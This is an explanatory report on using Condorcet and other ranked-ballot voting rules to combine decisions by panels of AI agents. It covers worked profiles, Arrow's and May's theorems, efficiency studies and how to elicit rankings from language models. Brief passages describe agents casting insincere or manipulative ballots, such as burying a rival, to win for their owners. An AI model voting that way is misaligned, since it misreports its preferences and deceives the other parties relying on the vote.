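# Condorcet voting with ranked ballots for collective decisions by AI agents

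## Ranked ballots, head-to-head majorities and why AI agents vote

Condorcet voting is a family of methods for choosing one option from several. Each voter ranks all the options from best to worst, and an option wins if it beats every other option by a majority in head-to-head comparisons. The methods are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Most writing on them concerns elections among people, but the voters can also be computer programs. Since 2023, researchers have published well over a hundred systems in which several AI programs discuss a task and must produce a single answer, so the designer of each system has to decide how to turn the programs' opinions into one answer.

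An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions to carry out a task. It is usually built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In this report, agents are also voters, and a panel is the group of agents that votes on one decision.

### When a panel must settle on one option

In many panels, a developer puts the same question to several copies of one model, or to several different models, and gets answers that disagree. *EMS* (2026) describes the basic method, in which each agent runs on a particular language model and answers without seeing the others' work, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Every extra agent takes computing time, so the paper proposes starting with the agents that seem most reliable and stopping once the votes already in decide the outcome, as five matching answers would on a panel of nine.

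Agents that work for different owners face another kind of choice. In an example from Nokia, the network-equipment company, robots from several firms share a warehouse, and one finds an unidentified object blocking a common area. The robots could store it in any of several places or put it in the dumpster. Vehicles in a platoon, a convoy under partly automatic control, have to agree on a speed and perhaps a route. Each vehicle's preference depends on fuel costs, wear and the urgency of its delivery. Agents may also represent people. A personal assistant could work out which meeting times or films its owner prefers, then vote with the other participants' assistants to choose one.

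Most systems in which language models decide together use discussion, but they also need a way to end it, such as a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) points out that a panel that insists on consensus can stall when its members don't all agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate among agents on legal questions, asks for unanimity first and falls back on a two-thirds threshold when the turns run out. Letting one agent hear the others and decide is quick, but Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) object in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* that the system then depends on a single agent, with its biases and faults.

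*Fair Agents* (2026) argues that agents representing several parties with a stake in a recommendation should use rules from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Anyone can inspect a voting rule, whereas coordination by conversation emerges from a model's training in ways nobody specified. However, the paper also cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a formal rule tended to maximise overall benefit. That comparison covered only one formal rule, though, and different voting rules can give very different results.

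### Correct answers and conflicting preferences

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of the purpose of voting, either of which can apply to the same set of ballots. On the first view, some options really are better than others, each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are, and the count should recover the truth, as when a panel answers an exam question. On the second, the voters have their own preferences, there is no correct outcome, and the count should find a good compromise, as when robots from rival firms vote.

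Condorcet studied voting as a way to find correct answers. In his model, each voter ranks a pair of options correctly with some probability *p* greater than one half. If *p* is 0.6 and nine agents judge the pair independently, a majority of at least five will be right about 73% of the time.

That gain depends on the agents making independent errors. Nine copies of one model that share a blind spot will make the same mistake, and in the extreme case their nine ballots carry no more information than one. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 debate systems and found that 81.5% of them used the same underlying model for every agent.

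When preferences conflict, there is no correct answer to check the vote against. A benchmark with known answers can test whether a panel picked the right chemical formula, but not whether three companies' robots picked the right place for a crate. Zhao and colleagues, who tested voting rules on multiple-choice questions, list this among the limitations of their work. An agent acting for one of several firms may also have a good deal to gain from a false ballot, while a copy of a model answering an exam question usually has nothing to gain.

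Some votes have features of both. Nokia suggests that vehicles on a road could vote on which other vehicles send unreliable warnings. Whether a vehicle's sensors work is a question of fact, but some of the voting vehicles may be running malicious software, and their votes would serve some purpose other than identifying unreliable vehicles.

### Nine agents and three plans

Suppose nine agents must choose one of three plans, A, B and C. Each agent submits a ranked ballot, which is its ordering of all the options from best to worst, with no measure of strength. The full set of ballots in one vote is the profile. In this case it looks like this:

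| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | C > B > A |
| 2 | B > C > A |

The comparison between A and B ignores C and counts how many agents rank each above the other. The four agents in the top row rank A above B and the other five rank B above A, so B wins by five to four. The remaining pairs work the same way. The margin of X over Y is the number of agents who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X.

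| Pair | Agents for each | Result | Winner's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 for A, 5 for B | B beats A | 1 |
| B and C | 6 for B, 3 for C | B beats C | 3 |
| A and C | 4 for A, 5 for C | C beats A | 1 |

The Condorcet winner is the option that beats every other option by a majority in head-to-head comparison. In this example, Plan B is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of its rivals. Plan A loses to both other plans, even though it has the most first-place rankings. A Condorcet rule (or Condorcet-consistent rule) is any voting rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

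B wins with only two first places out of nine because a majority prefers it to each alternative. If the panel adopted A, five of the nine agents would rather switch to B, and if it adopted C, six would. This argument for B is limited because the ballots record the order of the agents' preferences but not their strength. The four agents in the top row would cast the same ballots whether they thought B almost as good as A or nearly worthless.

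Lower rankings can change the head-to-head results even when every first choice stays the same. If the three agents who favour C instead rank C > A > B and the two who favour B rank B > A > C, A beats B by seven to two and C by six to three. A now wins both comparisons it previously lost, though first places are still split four, three and two. *Compare to Correct* (2026) gives two seven-ballot profiles whose first places both split three, two and two. A count of first choices elects A in both, but the head-to-head results differ and produce different winners. The paper applies this to a common technique in which one model answers a question many times. Each attempt yields a first choice and a confidence score, but no ranking of the other answers.

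A program can compute every pairwise comparison from one set of rankings, so the agents don't have to vote on each pair separately. With *m* options there are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, which means three comparisons for three plans and 45 for ten.

Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. In a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Condorcet rules differ in how they pick a winner in such cases. Many use the Smith set, the smallest group of options whose members each beat every option outside it. For the nine agents above, the Smith set contains only B. If the ballot has only three options and they form a cycle, it contains all three.

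### Other rules and other terms

Condorcet rules are usually compared with four other rules. Under plurality, each agent names one option and the most-named option wins. Under approval voting, each agent approves any number of options and the most-approved option wins. On each ballot, the Borda count gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so with three options a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. The option with the highest total wins. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) removes the option with the fewest first places, passes its ballots to their next choice, and repeats until one option remains. These rules can pick different winners from the same profile, and in the main example plurality would pick A over B.

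Rankings contain all the information that plurality, Borda and IRV need, but they do not determine an agent's approval ballot. An agent that ranks A > B > C might approve only A or both A and B. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), which tests whether language models vote tactically, therefore treats ranked and approval ballots separately. With three options, an agent can submit six possible rankings, or eight possible approval ballots if an empty one counts.

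That paper also assumes that every voter has a true ranking, and the other terms for tactical voting depend on the same assumption. An AI agent's true preferences are the ranking that follows from its instructions or its owner's interests. A sincere ballot reports those preferences. Manipulation is an insincere ballot, or a coalition's set of them, that produces a result the voters who cast it truly prefer. One common form is burying, in which a voter ranks a strong rival below its true position to make it lose. An agent that prefers A > B > C but submits A > C > B to hurt B's chances is burying B.

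In election theory, impartial culture is the assumption that each voter is equally likely to submit any ranking, independently of the other voters. With three options, each of the six rankings has a probability of one in six. This assumption makes calculation easy, but it poorly describes nine copies of one AI model, whose rankings will tend to be similar. Clones are options so alike that every ballot ranks them next to each other, as might happen when two agents propose nearly the same plan. The term refers only to options, not to copies of an agent.

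### Origins

Condorcet published his analysis in 1785, but the Catalan mystic and poet Ramon Llull had described elections by pairwise comparison some five centuries earlier. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, published a text of his that they place between 1274 and 1283. It includes a figure with 120 cells, one for each pair among 16 electors, who are also the candidates. The two people named in a cell leave the hall, the others state on oath which of the two is worthier, and the preferred one receives a dot. The person with the most dots wins, so anyone who won every comparison would be elected. A shorter tract, which Llull dated 1 July 1299, uses successive elimination instead. According to Drton, Hägele and colleagues (2001), in *The Augsburg Web Edition of Llull's Electoral Writings*, the electoral literature before 1990 overlooked Llull entirely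 and credited his system to Condorcet.

### What current systems use

Few AI systems count votes the way Llull or Condorcet proposed. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 52 systems in which language models cooperate, and none of them collects rankings for a vote. In 23 of the systems, a single agent (in one case, a small group) decides, usually because the designer gave it a role such as leader, judge or planner. Another 15 have no collective decision or do not specify one. The survey classes 13 as plurality, including five that seek unanimity. The last system chooses by a payoff function.

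Even the figure of 13 overstates how often designers have chosen plurality on its merits. Three of the systems play Werewolf or Avalon, party games whose rules prescribe the vote, and a fourth imitates the United States Supreme Court. Excluding these and the five that seek unanimity leaves four systems.

The larger survey by Motger and colleagues covers 141 studies published up to July 2025. The group decides in 52.3% of its 151 systems and a judge in 39.1%, which suggests a shift away from single deciders. Part of the difference must come from selection, because this survey admits only systems in which agents debate, while the older one also included simulated towns and software assembly lines. Of the 97 systems with a definite procedure for reaching the final answer, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% deliberate until all agree, and 10.3% use scoring, a category that mixes numerical ratings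 with ranks. Ranked ballots have no category of their own, so the newer survey doesn't change the older finding on them. Motger and colleagues add that the field settled on its usual design, including voting, by convention and without systematic comparison.

Ranked ballots have started to appear in tools and experiments. *MALLM* (2025), a software framework for discussions among language models, offers ranked voting alongside simple voting, approval voting and a method in which each agent distributes ten points. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, describes ranked voting in earlier work, where agents sort the answers and the one with the highest combined ranking wins. *L-MAD* also asks each agent to rank the candidate solutions without ties, and likens the method to a Borda count. Both methods choose a winner from positions on the ballots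 and don't check whether one option beats each of the others.

Switching such a system to a Condorcet rule would require no new ballots. It would also add little computation, since Zhao and colleagues note that running the agents takes far more than processing their votes. They also tested two Condorcet rules on rankings from language models and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was close to that of plurality.

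## Choosing between plurality, approval and Condorcet rules

When most agents on a panel want the same option, nearly any voting rule will elect it. The choice of rule matters on profiles like the one in the main example, where four agents rank A > B > C, three rank C > B > A and two rank B > C > A. Any of the three plans can win, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
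| IRV | B goes out with 2 first places, then C beats A by 5 to 4 | C |
| Borda | B 11, A 8, C 8 | B |
| Any Condorcet rule | B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3 | B |

Plurality elects A, the Condorcet loser, which loses its head-to-head comparisons with both B and C. Five of the nine agents rank A last, but three of them put C first and two put B first, so neither plan reaches A's four votes. Saari and Van Newenhizen, in *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, illustrate such vote splitting with the 1970 Senate election in New York, which the Conservative James Buckley won with about 39% of the vote while two more liberal opponents divided most of the rest.

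IRV can't elect a Condorcet loser, because its last round is a head-to-head comparison and a Condorcet loser loses all of those. However, it removes B in the first round, before the count compares B with either rival. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that with three options, IRV can miss a Condorcet winner only by removing it in the first round, since a Condorcet winner that survives that round wins the second. *BallotRank* (2026) examines two American elections in which IRV missed the Condorcet winner.

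B's victory is open to objection too. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* doubts that voters would often tolerate a winner with the fewest first places. This won't be a problem when copies of a model are answering a question, but a firm might complain if its robot's choice lost to a plan that only two agents ranked first. The best answer to that firm is that B won a majority against each rival.

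### Where an agent stops approving

Approval voting can give different results on this profile, depending on whether each agent approves only its top plan or its top two. Either ballot is consistent with the agent's ranking.

| Agents who approve two plans | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Only the two who rank B first | 4 | 2 | 5 | C |
| All nine | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |

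Every row has the same rankings and differs only in where agents stop approving. Defenders of approval voting can reply that this cutoff carries information a ranking would hide, since an agent that approves only A may see a wide gap between A and B. But if a developer tells language models to approve every acceptable plan, each model has to decide what "acceptable" means, and two models with identical rankings may decide differently. An agent may also move its cutoff to gain an advantage.

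### What each rule guarantees

| Rule | Always elects the Condorcet winner | Never elects the Condorcet loser | Exposure to vote splitting | What each agent submits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | High | One option |
| Approval | No | No | Low if agents approve all the similar options they like | Yes or no for each option |
| IRV | No | Yes | Lower than plurality, but a compromise option can go out early | A ranking |
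| Borda | No | Yes | Low, though copied options can change the result | A ranking |
| Condorcet rules | Yes | Yes, if the rule picks from the Smith set | None while there is a Condorcet winner | A ranking |

The last entry on vote splitting follows from the definition of a Condorcet winner. In the main example, B would still beat A without C on the ballot, and would still beat C without A. In general, removing losing options or adding options that the Condorcet winner beats doesn't change the Condorcet winner.

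A ranking requires more information from each agent than a plurality or approval ballot. With ten options there are 10 possible plurality ballots, 1,024 approval ballots and 3,628,800 rankings. This can be a burden for people, and Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, gives it as a reason to look for rules that need less information. A program can transmit any of these rankings in three bytes, so for AI agents the main difficulty is working out a meaningful ranking.

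Zhao and colleagues compare the rules on two further criteria. Monotonicity requires that moving the winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. IRV fails, while plurality, Borda and the Condorcet rule Ranked Pairs pass. Consistency requires that if two groups of agents each elect X, the combined group also elects X. Plurality and Borda pass, but IRV and Ranked Pairs fail. If a developer splits a large panel in half and uses Ranked Pairs, both halves could therefore choose one option even though the full panel would choose another.

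### Two options and May's theorem

With only two options, most of these differences vanish. Plurality, IRV, Borda and every Condorcet rule elect whichever option more agents prefer, and so does approval voting if each agent approves exactly one. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between agents doesn't change the result.
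- Neutrality: if every agent reverses its ballot, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and one more agent switches to it, it wins outright.

The argument is short for nine agents who each prefer X or Y. By anonymity, only the number of ballots for each option matters. Suppose X wins or ties with four ballots. By positive responsiveness, X would then win outright with five. But by neutrality, Y would also win or tie with four ballots, so X would not win outright with five. This is a contradiction, so an option with four ballots must lose and an option with five must win.

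A developer may have good reason to reject one of these conditions. Anonymity, for example, rules out giving more weight to the ballot of an agent with a much better record on questions of fact, even though doing so may produce more correct answers. But if the agents represent rival firms, the firms are unlikely to accept a vote that counts one firm's ballot twice.

### Arrow's theorem and independence

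A Condorcet rule extends majority rule to ballots with more than two options by applying it to each pair. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, with three or more options and at least two agents, no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four conditions one might want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains these conditions. The procedure must handle any set of rankings. If every agent ranks X above Y, the group must too. No single agent's preferences may always prevail. The group's order of X and Y may depend only on how the agents order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

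Pairwise majorities respect independence by construction, since the comparison between A and C ignores B. They fail on a different point, because they can form a cycle, which is not a ranking. Once a Condorcet rule picks a winner from a cycle, it breaks independence, as a panel of three shows:

| Agent | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C | A > C > B |
| 2 | B > C > A | C > A > B |
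| 3 | C > A > B | C > A > B |

In the first profile, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Suppose the rule elects A. In the second profile, B has moved to the bottom of every ballot, which makes C the Condorcet winner, so the rule must elect C. The winner has changed from A to C even though no agent has changed its order of A and C. If the rule had elected B or C in the first profile, moving a different option to the bottom would have changed the winner in the same way.

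Plurality violates independence even without a cycle. In the main example it elects A. If the three agents who rank C > B > A swapped their top two plans, B would win with five first places, although none of those agents had changed its order of A and B. A Condorcet rule can't switch between A and B in this way when both sets of ballots have a Condorcet winner. If A wins under the first set, a majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to B in the second set, so B can't win.

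*Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) lists independence among the method's advantages over plurality, runoffs and ranked-choice voting. Zhao and colleagues, however, mark Ranked Pairs, a Condorcet rule, as failing independence, along with plurality, Borda and IRV. These claims are compatible because Zhao and colleagues mark a rule as failing if a violation is possible, however rare. How much this matters for a Condorcet rule depends on how often the panel's rankings form cycles.

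Range voting, in which agents score every option and the highest total wins, satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover it because it uses scores instead of rankings. But range voting meets this criterion only if agents don't change their scores for two options when a third is added.

### How often other rules miss the Condorcet winner

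The standard measure is Condorcet efficiency, the percentage of elections with a Condorcet winner in which a rule elects that winner. Condorcet rules score 100% by definition.

Merrill (1984), in *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, estimated it for seven rules by simulating elections under two kinds of preference model. In a random society, each voter's liking for each option is an independent random number, so every ranking is equally likely, as in impartial culture. In a spatial model, voters and options are points in a space of political issues, and each voter prefers the options closest to it. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reprints Merrill's percentages for five options. The spatial figures here are for two correlated issues:

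| Rule | Random society | Spatial model, options as spread out as voters | Spatial model, options half as spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 | 57 | 21 |
| Approval | 67 | 74 | 73 |
| IRV | 88 | 78 | 34 |
| Borda | 85 | 86 | 84 |

Plurality and IRV do very badly when the options cluster near the centre of the voters' views. A central option then loses most of its first-place votes to close rivals on several sides, while the outermost options get the votes of everyone beyond them. Borda and approval voting are much less affected because they also give a central option credit from voters who rank it second.

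IRV and plurality seem to miss the Condorcet winner less often when the panel is small. Accurate Democracy also reprints results from Chamberlin and Cohen (1978), who simulated elections with four options. When the options were close together, IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 72% of elections with 21 voters but only 32% of those with 1,000. The figures for plurality were 59% and 27%.

Adding options hurts plurality in particular. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) calculates efficiency for three options and a very large electorate, assuming that every possible tally of the rankings is equally likely (impartial anonymous culture). Plurality's efficiency is 119/135, or about 88%, and Borda's is 41/45, or about 91%. *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections* (2021) finds that plurality's efficiency falls to 74% with four options and 61% with five.

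Results from real rankings vary even more. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, sampled elections with 30 voters and 15 options from data such as sports rankings, music charts and quality-of-life indicators. Across all their data, plurality and Borda each had an efficiency of 88% and IRV 94%. Where the rankings in an election were nearly identical, every rule reached at least 95%. But where each "voter" was an indicator for judging cities, such as a measure of quality of life, plurality dropped to 46% and IRV to 60%. Hansen built 61,566 seven-option elections from users' ratings of musical artists. Among the elections with a Condorcet winner, plurality elected it in 61%, approval voting with exactly two approvals per voter in 71%, and Borda in 82%.

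None of these voters were AI agents. Copies of one model would probably produce rankings like the nearly identical ones, so replacing plurality with a Condorcet rule would seldom change the winner. Rankings from agents that apply different criteria, such as cost, safety and speed, would probably be more like the city data, so the choice of rule could matter a good deal.

### The objection from strength of preference

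Condorcet efficiency measures agreement with head-to-head majorities, so it can't show that the Condorcet winner is the better option. The main objection to Condorcet rules is that the Condorcet winner sometimes isn't the better option, because rankings don't record how strongly voters prefer one option to another.

Suppose nine warehouse robots must put a crate in spot X or spot Y. Spot X saves five robots one minute a day each compared with Y, but delays the other four by 30 minutes a day each. X wins by five votes to four, and the robots together lose 115 minutes a day.

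Plurality, IRV and Borda would make the same choice, since with two options they all reduce to majority rule. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) explains that the vote can't determine which policy gives higher total welfare, because it shows only what share of the population prefers each policy, and total welfare also depends on how much each person gains or loses.

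Even with more than two options, Borda doesn't measure how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Suppose we add a third spot, Z, and the five robots rank X > Y > Z while the four rank Y > Z > X. Y gets 13 points, X gets 10 and Z gets 4, so Borda elects Y even though five of the nine robots rank X first. Every robot prefers Y to Z, yet removing Z from the ballot makes X the winner again. The gap between Y and X grew on the four robots' ballots because they ranked Z between them, and it would have grown just as much if X had delayed those robots by only a few seconds.

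Everyone can measure delays in minutes, so if the robots' logs record them, a program can add them up and choose Y without a vote. Most panels have no such unit, and the obvious substitute is to ask each agent for a score.

Scores from differently built agents don't share a common scale. Suppose two agents give X seven out of ten and Y six, while a third gives X one and Y nine. Y wins by 21 points to 15. The third agent may have far more at stake, or its model may use the whole scale while the others stay near the middle, and we can't tell which from the scores. Zhao and colleagues similarly criticize utilities that a designer imposes from outside as unstable and arbitrary. They add that even accurate utilities could let one agent with very large values decide for everyone.

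Rescaling the scores doesn't solve this. Accurate Democracy describes a method Merrill proposed in 1988, which adjusts each ballot so its scores average zero and have the same spread as every other ballot's. That puts the agents on a common scale but also erases any real difference in how much they care. With two options, every adjusted ballot gives +1 to one and −1 to the other (unless the agent scores them equally), so the count becomes a majority vote again.

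Scores also encourage exaggeration. If the four robots' 30 minutes can outweigh five votes, the five have a reason to report that X saves them an hour. Comparing median scores instead of totals limits how much one extreme ballot can change the result. According to *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017), medians are less open to insincere voting because they ignore some of the information that totals use, but this also makes them inefficient when voters are sincere. In the paper's simulations, where voters lay along a single left–right scale with the ideal candidate at the centre, majority rule was better than medians at identifying that candidate.

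These replies are strongest when the agents have conflicting preferences. When a panel seeks a correct answer, the agents usually have no motive to exaggerate, and a score can express confidence. A developer can compare each model's scores with its record on questions with known answers, then correct for overconfidence. A developer can't check scores for strength of preference this way, such as how much a firm minds where a crate goes.

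Simulations suggest that a voting rule can ignore the strength of preferences with little loss of utility on average. Merrill also measured social-utility efficiency, on which a rule scores 100 if it always elects the option with the highest average utility and 0 if it does only as well as a random pick. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, scored 93 in the five-option random society. Borda scored 95, approval 90, IRV 82 and plurality 70. In the spatial model with crowded options, Black's rule and approval both scored 96, IRV 40 and plurality −1.

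However, these models draw every voter's utilities in the same way, so they seldom produce cases where a majority has little at stake and a minority has a lot. Evidence from people is mixed. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) used the scores that Americans gave presidential candidates in surveys from 1972 to 1984. Approval and Condorcet voting chose candidates with very similar average utility, while plurality chose candidates with significantly lower average utility. But *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, 2022) describes an experiment with monetary payoffs in which plurality produced a higher total payoff than Borda or approval, despite electing the Condorcet winner less often.

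Condorcet rules ignore strength of preference, but that is little reason to prefer plurality, which also ignores it and discards every preference below first place. This limitation matters most when the stakes are very unequal and someone can verify them.

### When a simpler ballot is enough

Plurality is enough for any choice between two options. It is also enough when one option has more than half of the first-place votes, because that option beats every other head to head and every Condorcet rule would elect it. A panel of nine agents could therefore vote on first choices and submit full rankings only if no option gets five votes. Plurality also suits open-ended questions that agents answer without seeing one another's work, since they have no common list to rank.

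Approval voting is enough when each agent's preferences only divide the options into two classes, such as meeting times its owner can and can't attend. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) proves that the most-approved option then wins or ties every head-to-head comparison. An agent that approves both of two options, or neither, has no preference between them, so the margin is the difference in approvals. If seven assistants approve Tuesday and five approve Thursday, Tuesday wins by two, however many assistants approve both.

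Approval voting can also work well with finer preferences if the designer fixes how many options each agent approves. In simulations of small panels, Ianovski found that approving half the options did extremely well on every measure of welfare when voters preferred the options nearest to them in a spatial model. *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, reproduces a 1977 table by Robert Weber that rates rules by the average utility of their winners. With ten options, plurality scores 51, approving half scores 83 and Borda scores 95. Approving half therefore closes most of the gap between plurality and Borda without requiring agents to rank the options.

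A Condorcet rule is most useful when there are several serious options, the agents disagree and each agent ranks every option. Incomplete ballots can remove much of its advantage over IRV. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, simulated elections using survey data on Americans' political views. With complete ballots and four candidates, IRV winners in Alaska were on average 36% further from the median voter than Condorcet winners. When voters could leave distant candidates unranked, and about a third of voters ranked only one candidate, the difference between the two methods almost vanished in most states.

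## Collecting rankings from AI agents

A Condorcet rule needs a ranking from every agent. The developer has to ask for each one, because a language model has no stored ranking that a program can read. The agent's answer can depend on the form of the question, the order of the options and whether the agent has seen other agents' votes.

### Three ways to ask

A developer can ask an agent for the whole order at once, ask which option it prefers in every pair, or ask for a score for each option and sort the scores. These methods need very different numbers of calls (separate requests to the model):

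| Method | Calls for five options | Calls for ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whole order | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair, asked once | 10 | 45 |
| Every pair, asked in both orders | 20 | 90 |
| A separate score for each option | 5 | 10 |

With nine agents and ten options, asking each agent for a full ranking takes nine calls, while asking each agent about every pair in both orders takes 810.

Asking an agent for a full ranking in one prompt takes the fewest model calls, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle. But the agent has to compare all the options in one reply, and it may omit one, repeat one or add one that wasn't on the list. Its ranking may also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the options.

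Asking an agent to choose between two options is simpler than asking for a full ranking, and Condorcet rules count these pairwise choices directly. However, a model may favour an option because of its position in the question, so careful developers ask in both orders. The answers may also be inconsistent with any ranking, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An efficient sorting procedure can order ten options with at most 22 comparisons instead of 45, but it would never detect such inconsistencies because it infers the other results.

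Sorting each agent's scores into a ranking removes the need for a common scale across agents. Ties are a bigger problem, because a model that scores ten options in whole numbers will often give two of them the same score. If the model scores each option in a separate call, it doesn't see the other options, and its standard may drift between calls. Asking for all the scores in one call avoids this, but then the order of the list matters again.

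A developer could also combine the methods by asking for the full ranking five times, shuffling the list each time, and then asking only about the pairs whose order keeps changing. For ten options with three such pairs, each presented in both orders, this takes 11 calls, whereas asking about every pair in both orders takes 90.

### How format and order changed early models' votes

In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both now well out of date, with 180 students who had voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on urban projects in Zurich. They collected 180 ballots from a model for each setting. The ballots covered 24 projects and came in four kinds: approve any number, approve exactly five, distribute ten points, or rank a top five.

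Kendall's tau was used to compare the resulting orders of the projects. It is 1 if two lists put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The average across ballot formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2. When voters could approve any number of projects, the median number approved was ten for the students, seven for LLaMA-2 and five for GPT-4. When voters had ten points to distribute, LLaMA-2 often gave out more than ten.

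Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's collective order so much that only about 40% of pairs kept their order (tau = −0.2). GPT-4's order changed less, but reversing the projects' ID numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list, so a developer couldn't have fixed the problem by subtracting a constant bonus for early positions. A developer also couldn't have spotted the problem by reading individual ballots, because each came with a convincing explanation.

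Yang and colleagues suggest that distributing points may suit language models better than ranking. The evidence is weak, since it comes from two old models and a ballot on which they ranked only five of 24 projects. We can infer little from it about how well a current model can rank five options.

### Checking a ballot

A program can check that a ranking contains every option exactly once. If a ranking fails this check, the safest response is to reject the ballot and ask the agent again, with the same limit on retries for every agent. Repairing the ballot, for example by putting a missing option last, would add a preference that the agent never expressed.

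Asking for the same ranking several times, with the options shuffled, tests whether a valid ballot is stable. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question 100 times, with the options in a random order each time. They reused the same 100 orders when they changed something else in the prompt, so the order of the options couldn't explain a difference in the answers. Random labels are also useful, given what happened when GPT-4's ID numbers changed.

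A developer who asks an agent to rank the same options several times should still count only one ballot for that agent. If the agent ranks X above Y in seven of ten repeats, its ballot can put X above Y, and if it splits five to five, the ballot can record a tie. Entering all ten rankings would give that agent more weight than agents with fewer rankings. Repetition can't show that a ranking is correct, since a model may make the same mistake every time.

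### Cycles within one agent's answers

Suppose an agent is choosing among three suppliers, A, B and C. It prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B delivers faster, and C to A because C is more reliable. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle, so no ranking matches all three.

Researchers have usually treated such cycles as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this explanation on seven open-weight models (models released for anyone to run). The tasks were to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people in a dilemma where a runaway car must hit someone. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

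If a model had one ranking plus independent noise, its choices would satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for noise around one ranking to explain, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

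Choices can break the condition without forming a cycle. For example, if the model picked A over C only 65% of the time, its majority choices would still give the ranking A > B > C. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced a cycle in the car dilemma. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers come from a mixture of several consistent rankings. Such a mixture can produce a cycle. Suppose an agent answers from each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B a third of the time. Over many repeats, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. If it picks a ranking afresh for each question, a single round of three questions produces a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or one in three. If the developer asks for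 the whole order, the agent never gives a cycle, but its ranking changes from one request to the next. Majorities on a panel can form a cycle in the same way, even if every agent is consistent.

The researchers fitted a statistical model that allowed up to five rankings per language model. Gemma 4 31B needed one on three of the tasks but about three on the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five on the car dilemma and about three even on city populations, a question of fact. Two of its rankings put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third among the 50 cities, while its most common ranking put Denver 41st. When the researchers predicted the answers to pairs they had held back, a mixture of rankings did as well as or better than a single ranking in most cases.

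The evidence against a single ranking with independent noise is stronger than the evidence for any particular set of rankings. The researchers acknowledge that noise correlated across questions could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have no independent confirmation that the inferred rankings exist. On artificial data, their method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so estimates near five are the least certain.

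If the mixture explanation is right, the best response to a cycle depends on the purpose of the vote. When an agent is choosing a supplier, its rankings may differ because they reflect different criteria, and its owner can tell it how to weigh price against reliability. On a question of fact, at least one of the rankings must be wrong, and repeating the question will only show how often the agent makes each error.

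Models that grade other models' work are inconsistent too. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Max compare 21 language models' answers to the same instructions. It judged each pair in both orders, and they recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order. They report a non-transitivity rate of 67.96%, which is the share of answers in at least one inconsistent group. This rate overstates how common strict cycles are, because ties also count. If A beats B but C ties with both, all three answers count.

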